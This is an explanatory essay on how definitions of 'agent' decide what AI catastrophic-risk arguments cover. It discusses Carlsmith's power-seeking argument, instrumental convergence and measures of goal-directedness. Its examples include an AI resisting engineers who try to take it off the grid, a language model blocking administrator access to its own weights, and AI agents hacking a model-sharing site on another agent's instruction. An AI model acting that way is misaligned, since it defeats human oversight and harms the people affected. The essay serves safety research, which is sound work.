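# Does defining dangerous systems as non-agents weaken safety arguments?

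## How a definition of "agent" decides what a safety argument covers

In AI safety, an agent is a system that selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about. A chess program that picks a move because it expects the move to lead to a win is a simple example, and a person booking a flight is an everyday one. Many of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic begin with a premise about agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes agents roughly as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

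Other writers define "agent" differently, which matters because a safety argument covers only the systems that satisfy its premises. An argument about agents therefore leaves out non-agents, the systems that fail its definition of "agent". Depending on the definition, non-agents can include neural networks whose weights no longer change, programs that only answer questions, and models that only predict. Some of these may be very capable. If such a system could still help to bring about a catastrophe, it is not obvious what anyone gains by showing that it is not an agent.

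### The agent loop

*Advanced nonagent*, a reference entry by Yudkowsky last updated in 2016, describes the usual picture of an agent as a loop of five steps. The system observes the world, builds a model from its observations, uses the model to forecast the effects of its available actions, chooses an action by how much it values the forecast consequences, and carries out that action. It then observes the result and repeats the loop. For example, a program in charge of an electrical grid would read the meters, estimate demand, forecast what would follow from opening each of several lines, and open the line with the best forecast.

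The program might still keep the lights on if some of these steps were removed or changed. Without the last step, it prints a switching plan and an engineer decides whether to throw the switch. With a different choosing step, it might pick whatever action a human engineer would most likely have taken, whether or not that action does best in its own forecast. Without any forecasting or choosing, it is a list of responses, such as opening a particular breaker if a particular line overloads.

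Yudkowsky calls capable systems with an incomplete loop "advanced nonagents" or "pseudoagents". People usually propose them hoping that leaving out a step removes the danger but keeps the system useful. He warns that the step may be inseparable from the others in practice, or that the system without it may be safe but useless. A design that only computes probabilities, for instance, might manage its own reasoning badly, since deciding what to think about next is a choice by consequences. Restricting a system's output channel does not by itself remove a step. A program that can only write text still completes the loop if it picks the text for its effects on readers, because writing is then how it acts.

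### The argument from agency

The version of the argument that most later writers discuss comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He restricts it to systems that meet three conditions. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that the system uses a model of the world to work out plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. Strategic awareness means that this model shows, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people. The argument then runs as follows, each premise assuming the ones before it:

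1. By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power, with very large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
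5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that power, resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals tend to seek them. Carlsmith gives the example of a grid controller whose faulty objective makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This is harmful, but it doesn't threaten anyone's long-term future. The controller would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. Carlsmith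 expects that a system which meets his conditions, and which misbehaves because it plans for a faulty objective, will by default also seek power in some situations. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, training might produce planners that never consider seizing power, though he suspects it would be "a delicate dance" to keep a well-informed planner from noticing a useful option.

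On this reasoning, we should expect a system to seek power by default if, in some situation, it would be planning in pursuit of a bad objective, power would promote that objective, and the system's models put it in a position to recognise this. Comparing these conditions with the agent loop shows why agency matters so much to the prediction. A system that makes no forecasts has no way to recognise that power would help, and one that makes forecasts but does not choose by them can represent the usefulness of power without behaving any differently.

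The instrumental convergence thesis is disputed even for full agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often made together: that power would help agents reach a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports the safety argument's conclusion, and he finds that the leading defences do not establish it. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, proves that power is a convergent goal in several senses for idealised agents that maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted value of outcomes). But he also proves that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without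 knowing its goals, so the first result is less useful for prediction than it seems, except perhaps for agents with a good chance of gaining near-total power.

Both sides of that exchange are arguing about how agents behave, which assumes that AI systems will have goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. They cite Carlsmith's argument for it, that goal pursuit is useful for complicated tasks and so people will build it in or training will produce it. They also cite an argument against it from the engineer Eric Drexler, who holds that advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind is both possible and desirable.

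### Where Carlsmith draws the line

Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if its workings are close enough to planning with a model that one can predict its behaviour on that basis, whatever algorithm it uses. MuZero and AlphaGo, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, qualify, while thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill do not. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, and whether a text predictor such as GPT-3 plans internally while it writes. A system that merely generates plans does not qualify, because it does not select its outputs to promote objectives of its own. A system that can only answer questions may qualify if it selects its answers to promote such objectives. The wider argument also requires strategic awareness, which AlphaGo lacks because its model of the world covers only the board.

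He acknowledges that these boundaries are soft, and lists "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity" among his top candidates for how such arguments might mislead. He later adds that he has tried to build the prediction about power-seeking into his definition of agentic planning, but that the prediction may not hold for looser versions of the concept. A writer can shift from a weak version at one point in the argument to a strong version at another without noticing.

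### What follows when a system falls outside

The argument from agency has the form "if a system is an agent under Carlsmith's definition, it is dangerous". If a system is not an agent under that definition, the argument doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Concluding that it is not dangerous would be denying the antecedent, the same fallacy as concluding that a mushroom is safe to eat because it is not a death cap.

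The same point holds when the argument deals in probabilities. Write A for "the system is an agent" and C for "the system causes a catastrophe". Then

$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(C \mid \neg A)$$

The argument from agency supports a high value of P(C | A), the risk from an agent. It gives no estimate of P(C | ¬A), the risk from a non-agent, which is the probability that applies if the system turns out not to be an agent.

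Discovering that a system lacks some feature can provide new information about it, but tightening a definition does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine systems each carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and a tenth, the only agent among them, carries 10 per cent. If a stricter definition reclassifies the tenth as a non-agent, its risk is still 10 per cent, and the average risk among "non-agents" rises from 1 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

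It can still be reasonable to think that non-agents are safer, and Carlsmith argues for this directly. Systems that do not seek power can do a lot of harm, he writes, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they will not try to keep that power when people move to stop them. So it is much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential. This separate argument seems to be the best reason for keeping the category, but it relies on people being able and willing to intervene, and it concerns power-seeking, which is narrower than agency.

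A system that fails Carlsmith's test for agency may also fall under a related argument, which he sketches in a footnote without referring to agents. If a system reliably promotes a certain type of outcome across many complex circumstances, will continue to do so in a new one, and would promote that outcome by seeking power there, then one should expect it to seek power there. The argument depends mainly on the second condition, and Carlsmith thinks the case is weaker when training has selected against visible power-seeking. He prefers the version that includes planning.

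### Plausibility against coverage

If every agent in a broad class seeks power, then so does every agent in a narrower class within it, but the converse does not hold. Narrowing the definition of "agent" can therefore only help a universal premise about agents, though the premise then no longer covers the systems left out. Premises about what agents do "by default" may not benefit in the same way, since the narrower class might happen to contain the exceptions. The same trade-off still applies to them as long as the narrowing keeps the systems whose features make power-seeking likely.

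*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a range of systems that a definition of "agent" might include. A narrow definition covers only utility maximisers, which always do whatever best promotes one fixed ranking of outcomes given their beliefs. For many such rankings, a maximiser has reason to seek control of nearly everything. But the calculation is intractable, so no physical system is a true maximiser, and a premise restricted to true maximisers covers nothing that anyone could build. A broad definition includes even a thermostat. Between the thermostat and the maximiser, Grace places thermostats with better algorithms, then one that also operates the windows, and eventually a system that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace also imagines a machine that reliably tidies houses using a huge number of if-then reflexes. There is no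 reason to expect this machine to find strange new ways to tidy or to make itself more single-minded.

Commercial pressure may well favour systems that are "goal-directed" in the way the tidying machine is, but the claim that goal-directed systems will fight for control is plausible only for systems much closer to the maximiser. An argument that combines these two premises is invalid because it uses "goal-directed" for different parts of the range. Carlsmith warned about this shift in meaning.

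*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with scores on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has agency only in the most minimal sense, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps its room has a modest amount, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, does not usually count as an agent because it only predicts. These scores describe systems better than a yes-or-no label does, but anyone making a safety argument still has to specify which combinations of scores make its premises true, and this again separates the systems the argument covers from those it doesn't.

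### Three errors and five test cases

A definition of "agent" can go wrong in a safety argument in three ways. First, it can exclude a dangerous system, so that the argument gives no reason to worry about it. Second, it can lead someone to conclude wrongly that an excluded system is safe. The first problem can occur without the second. Carlsmith, for example, excludes systems that only generate plans, but he states at the start that his is not the only version of the worry, so he has reached no verdict on whether they are safe. Third, the definition can be too wide to be useful. If thermostats are agents, the general claim that "agents seek power" is plainly false, and the weaker claim that "agents tend to bring something about" gives no reason for fear.

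Definitions differ in which of these errors they risk. The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether treating a system as an agent helps to predict it, while Zachary Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Five cases help to compare such tests, and Carlsmith's definition already includes some of them and excludes others.

| Test case | What it does | Standing under Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning |
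|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches the heating when the temperature crosses a threshold | Outside: it does no planning with a model |
| Fixed policy | Maps each situation to an output by a rule that no longer changes | Open: he does not require learning after training, so it depends on whether the rule amounts to planning |
| Planning tool | Returns a plan and leaves the acting to people | Outside if it merely generates plans; inside if it picks its outputs to promote an objective |
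| Predictor | Gives probabilities for statements or observations | Open: it may or may not plan internally |
| Human institution using AI | Pursues its aims through staff and software together | Set apart as "human" |

Institutions are hard to classify because they can run the whole agent loop even if none of their software does. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human for the purposes of his argument, and adds that this "need not imply: innocuous".

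## Definitions that ask whether "agent" is the best description of the behaviour

Carlsmith's test for planning depends on what helps predict a system's behaviour, and Daniel Dennett based his account of belief and desire on the same idea. Researchers have since turned Dennett's account into formulas, so one can work out which systems it counts as agents and how well that classification indicates danger.

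### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's materials. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance relies on what the system is for. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this method fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium.

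An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's starting rule is to credit the system with every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises this downwards as needed.

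Treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts what people will do almost all the time. It also works on a chess computer, which will not take your knight if doing so would lose it a rook. The strategy often fails to pick out the exact move, but it can cut a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen. It even works a little on lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes "gets tricked" into a worse one, and this was a good guide to protecting a water pump. Dennett does not separate real believers from things that we merely treat as believers. In his view, a believer is just a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity.

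That seems to count everything as an agent, an objection he raises himself. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is. He answers that we gain nothing from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and desire to fit.

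The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who could predict people by tracking every particle would gain nothing from the intentional stance either, so perhaps having beliefs depends on who is watching. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they might not see that countless other movements, even by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. In his view, people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

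This pattern, in which many routes lead to one result, also makes a capable opponent hard to stop. If the broker's phone is dead, the broker will find another. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett discusses an animal that seeks food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs, and doubts that a physiological description would reveal what these behaviours have in common. A thermostat has only one way to warm a room. Dennett grants it a few belief-like states, but notes that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if attached to different equipment. If it were given eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would become harder to say that its states were about anything except the temperature of this room.

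### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent or as a device. It compares two kinds of explanation for how the system's outputs follow from its inputs. A device explanation is a rule that maps the history so far directly to probabilities for the next output. An agent explanation combines a goal, expressed as a utility function, with a policy that picks the best action for that goal except for some proportion of mistakes.

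Write M_d for the probability that devices would have produced the observed outputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration and weighted by their prior plausibility. M_g is the same average for agents. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The possible devices chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell in front, which allows roughly 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The numbers below are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation.

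| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92 per cent) |

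A gap of about 7, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of more than 900 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon counts even more strongly as agency, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even a clumsy success is unlikely without a goal. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains a triangle's wall-following better than a desire to avoid walls does.

The triangle in the switching case was classified as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents whose goals change. With fixed goals, the agent explanation scored 92.14 and the device explanation scored better. An observer who had not thought of changeable goals would have called the same triangle a device.

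Fixed policies can easily qualify as agents under these definitions. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which is entirely reactive but plays Go at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a great deal.

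Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how the observer penalises complexity. One standard choice halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. But a device program can itself consist of a planner plus a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more bits than the agent description plus the planner. The evidence for "agent" therefore cannot exceed the fixed amount set by the planner's length, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising computing time as well, so that a device is penalised for the computation it needs to imitate a planner. If agents are not penalised for their own planning, however, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability, which means two competent analysts could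 disagree about whether a safety argument covers a given system.

### Goal-directedness as a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two labels with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To compute it, one picks the variables to treat as the system's decisions and a utility function U that might explain them. A system could pursue U well or badly, so the next step is to construct a predicted policy for each attainable level of expected utility. Many policies may reach a given level. MacDermott and colleagues use the most random of these (the one with maximum entropy), because it assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does at U. Whichever predicted policy best matches the real one sets the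 score:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's real policy, Π_U is the set of predicted policies, Pa_D is whatever the decision D directly depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The last term is the log-probability of guessing the choice at random.

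Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it can tell which and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best predicted policy also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln\tfrac{1}{2}\approx -0.50+0.69=0.19$$

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, regardless of its direction.

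MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function does not change a system's score, and that a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. They also show that if a system influences a target only through an intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. So if a system is steering towards an outcome next week, its pursuit of tomorrow's steps will already show up in the score, and an evaluator need not wait for the outcome to find evidence of a goal. But for the same reason, an evaluator cannot tell from the score whether the system pursues the intermediate state for its own sake.

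The experiments use CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which the system must reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero, and the score for the best-fitting goal that a small neural network could find fell from 26.1 to 0.09. A second test made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and four in each direction. Scores for optimal policies mostly fell, from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. When the goal was not specified in advance, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares, which looked like good pursuit of a narrower goal.

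### Rocks, reflexes and the five test cases

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, whereas *Agents and Devices* compares it with a mechanical rule. This difference matters for very simple objects, such as a rock that has rolled into a drainpipe and blocks it. Suppose the rock is modelled as having one choice, to stay or to roll away, with the blocked pipe as the target. The rock always stays, and only staying keeps the pipe blocked, so it scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that never misses its cheese. The modeller can avoid this result by denying that the rock has a choice, but has then settled part of the question before measuring anything.

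The rock looks much less like an agent once we allow "it never moves" as a rival explanation. It can still look somewhat like one if we judge descriptions only by their length. Suppose the pipe is irregular inside and the rock happens to fill it perfectly. Listing the rock's contours would take pages, while "the shape that seals this pipe" takes six words. But this short description only sums up what the rock has done. It gives no reason to expect the rock to seek out another pipe, or to keep this one sealed if anything changes.

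The definitions imply roughly the following for the five test cases:

| Test case | *Agents and Devices* | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A close call, since the rule and the goal are about equally simple | High for room temperature |
| Fixed policy | Agent, if a goal explains its outputs more simply than its weights do | High, if its outputs reliably bring about the target |
| Planning tool | Agent, if a goal is the simplest explanation of its plans | High for outcomes in the world only if people act on the plans |
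| Predictor | Possibly an agent, with accuracy as its goal | High for accuracy, zero for events it cannot affect |
| Human institution using AI | Agent, if one goal explains the joint behaviour of staff and software | High, if the analyst scores their decisions together |

This covers more than Carlsmith's definition does. Neither measure depends on how the system works internally, so a developer could not exempt a dangerous program from the definition by replacing its planner with a network that makes the same moves.

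### Any behaviour maximises something

One argument that advanced AI will have goals starts from theorems about coherent preferences. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, states the classic theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a system's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the system always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One of the conditions rules out preference cycles, and Levine explains that a system with such a cycle will pay to trade around it and end up poorer. Competition may therefore favour systems that behave as if they maximise something.

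Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that the theorem implies very little when an "outcome" can be an entire history of the universe. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, whatever a system does, some utility function ranks that exact history above all others. For example, a lamp that flickers at random perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to its own sequence of flickers and 0 to everything else. If being an agent means maximising some utility function, then the lamp is an agent, and the definition is too broad to be useful.

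Dennett's reply to the lectern also applies to the lamp. Nobody could have written down the lamp's utility function before watching it flicker, so the function predicts nothing. A penalty on complexity leads to the same conclusion. Listing 100 random moves in four directions takes 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, in the units of the gridworld table. The device and agent explanations of the random triangle take 141.6 and 144.1, so both are longer than the list, and a utility function that singles out that one path would have to contain the list.

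MacDermott and colleagues prefer to restrict which variables the goal can refer to. Given a rich enough set of utility functions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they recommend scoring policies on other variables, such as the state of the world afterwards. This helps only if those variables don't record the actions. If the "state of the world" includes a complete log of what the system did, a trivial utility function can reward exactly what the log contains, which again gives the policy the maximum score.

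Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, change the comparison instead. Some utility function always fits, so they ask how likely a policy is to turn up if one draws a reward function at random and solves for a near-optimal policy, compared with drawing the policy itself at random:

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{random reward, then near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random policy})}$$

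A stricter version uses rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere, which should favour policies that look far ahead. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart estimates the ratio. On 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions, the most useful feature was whether a policy got stuck repeating one state, followed by how many other states it could reach. High-scoring policies avoided getting stuck and kept more states within reach, both of which earlier work had linked to power-seeking. The result is attractive for a safety argument because it ties the label to the behaviour that people worry about, but it was shown only in tiny environments with randomly drawn rewards.

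Shah's objection is correct but limited. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts its logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) likewise argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. Current training methods provide a separate, more direct reason to expect goals. Levine notes that reinforcement learning is the dominant way of training AI agents and that it scores their actions with an explicit reward. This empirical argument also has a gap, because a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal.

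### The eye of the beholder

Each of these repairs requires the analyst to choose a list of goals, a penalty on complexity, a target variable or a way of drawing rewards. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

Rajcic and Søgaard offer some counterexamples that weaken MEG only a little. They imagine a mouse in a maze without cheese, a stone that craves cheese, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns. In all three cases, random behaviour looks optimal because it is as good as any other. But MEG gives a score of zero when no choice affects the utility, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this may already deal with the stone. They add that zero is also the highest possible score in such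 cases, so every behaviour ties. That seems a fair reason to read zero as "no evidence of a goal" rather than "no goal".

Their point about granularity is more troublesome. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or just something yellow. In a maze with one piece of yellow cheese, all four goals would lead it along the same path. They compare the mouse to a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights. Its goal could be "keep people out until the task is finished" or simply "keep people out". Both would fit the same logs until the task ended, but the difference between them could matter enormously.

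Behaviour is even harder to model when other systems are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. Modelling what each mouse thinks about the other quickly becomes intractable.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights, but it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly. But many different weight settings can compute the same function, so raw weights are probably one of the hardest places to look for goals. Xu and Rivera had more success with a language model's internal activations.

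Dennett had already accepted that two rival interpretations of a person might be equally good. He denied that this made belief subjective, because how well each interpretation predicts is a matter of fact. This ambiguity is sometimes harmless for safety purposes. If controlling the maze would help the mouse whether it wants this cheese, any cheese or anything yellow, we can predict that it will try to gain control even if we don't know which of these it wants. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the possible goals differ in scope, because a goal that ends with the task may give no reason to seek lasting power.

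### What a safety argument gets from a good description

People who work on AI safety often rely on this family of definitions. Xu and Rivera, for example, worry about an advanced system that is "well-modeled as *goal-directed*", since it might pursue a goal its makers did not intend. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that researchers debate how much sense it will make to treat future systems as agents, given the information available, rather than whether those systems will "be agents". *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is the best available tool for explaining language models, and that experimenters already use its vocabulary everywhere.

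If we define an agent as a system that we can predict well by assuming it pursues a goal, then "agents pursue their goals" is close to true by definition, and all the difficulty lies in showing that the system is an agent in the situations that matter. Evaluators mostly watch a system where it has no real chance to seize power, but the safety argument concerns what it would do if it had one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG applies only to the situations it was computed on, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations. They suggest that changing the system's circumstances and seeing which goals still predict its behaviour might separate real goals from spurious ones. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues is based on a similar idea.

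A low score is even less informative. The system may have no goals, or the analyst may have left the right goal off the list, picked the wrong variables, or failed to allow for goals that change. MacDermott and colleagues also note that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness is not evidence that a system has no goals. Under these definitions, calling a system a "non-agent" often means only that no goal on the analyst's list predicted its behaviour well, which is a poor basis for calling a powerful system safe.

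### Measurements on language models

These measures are hard to apply to language models. MacDermott and colleagues note that computing MEG for a model with respect to its own text would not be very informative, because of the triviality problem. A useful measurement requires a target in the outside world and the ability to run many alternative policies in the same environment.

Xu and Rivera tested their method on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, correcting some copies on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens per example, as a stand-in for a sparse reward. They then trained a classifier on the copies' internal activations. It correctly ranked new copies, fine-tuned on a different set of problems, by how many tokens had been corrected. This kind of training therefore leaves a trace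 that can be detected across datasets. The result does not show that the copies had goals, since learning from one token per example does not obviously require a model to look ahead or to want anything.

A more direct approach is to compare what a model does with what it could do. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe, *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (Everitt et al., 2025) first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled settings, then predicts how well it would do if it used them fully. Suppose a model almost always picks the taller of two blocks when asked, but builds its tower from the wrong blocks half the time. The shortfall would suggest that it is not fully using its abilities. Unlike MEG, this method distinguishes low effort from low skill. But it measures effort towards the assigned goal, so a model working hard on some other goal could appear to be making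 little effort.

The best-known measure of how agentic AI has become is the time horizon, which involves no definition of goals. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that the system completes about half the time. Levine reports that the horizon on a set of software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. It doubled about every seven months on average and has been doubling faster recently.

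A long horizon is some evidence of goal-directedness. A task that takes a person sixteen hours usually has many steps that depend on each other, and nobody completes it by accident, so "it is trying to finish the task" becomes a very useful way to predict what the system will do. The trend gives less information about whether a system has goals that nobody assigned, whether it would keep a goal after its user withdrew it, or whether it would seek power along the way. But assigned goals can also be dangerous. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Levine reports that another AI agent, not a human, gave them this goal.

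## A causal test: would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

A rock that blocks a drainpipe by chance can look like an agent if we judge it only by how well a goal describes it. We can tell that the rock has no goal by widening the pipe, because the rock will not grow to keep it blocked.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of experiment into a definition in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They take from Dennett the idea that an agent produces its outputs for reasons. For example, a firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different amount.

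They see two problems with Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agent and device explanations. If a system makes just one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already about as short as possible, so mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. And an observer who looks only at what a system does cannot tell whether its behaviour fits a goal by chance or because the system is pursuing that goal. Asking what the system would do in other circumstances avoids both problems, but it requires running an experiment or knowing enough about the system to predict the result.

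### Occasions and mechanisms

The test separates what happens on one occasion from the rule behind it. *Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a later post by an overlapping group of researchers (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), uses the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn. The object-level variables are whether he turns on the sprinkler today and how green the grass is afterwards. The mechanism variables behind them are, respectively, his watering policy and the way grass responds to water. A mechanised causal graph is a diagram of both kinds of variable, with arrows for direct causal influence.

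Suppose a gardener replaces the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water. If Mr Jones learns of this and waters less, the graph gets an arrow from the grass mechanism to his watering policy, because his knowledge of how the grass behaves shapes that policy. At the object level, the influence runs the other way, from the sprinkler to the grass.

The experimenter has to intervene on the mechanism in a way that the system can learn about. If a neighbour sprays the grass with green paint after Mr Jones has turned on the sprinkler, it is too late for Mr Jones to respond. That is an object-level intervention, and his failure to adapt to it is not evidence that he lacks a goal.

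Mechanisms usually don't depend on one another. For instance, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Researchers who build causal models often assume that all mechanisms are independent in this way. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when one of the mechanisms is an agent's policy, so an arrow between two mechanisms can be a sign that an agent is present.

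### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

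A mouse that goes right can succeed in two ways. It can keep its footing when the cheese is on the right, or slip when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore

$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70$$

Going left succeeds in all the other cases, so it has a probability of 0.30, and the mouse should go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two values swap and the mouse should go left. The same formula gives the best choice for other settings:

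| Chance of keeping its footing (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Value of going right | Value of going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

With p = 0.25, the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. It should therefore head left to reach the cheese on the right. A mouse that learned to do this would be responding to where its choices take it, and not just running towards food.

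With q = 0.6, even an ideal agent would keep going right, because going right is still better. An experimenter who tried only this intervention might conclude that the mouse goes right from habit. The test works only if the intervention changes which policy is best.

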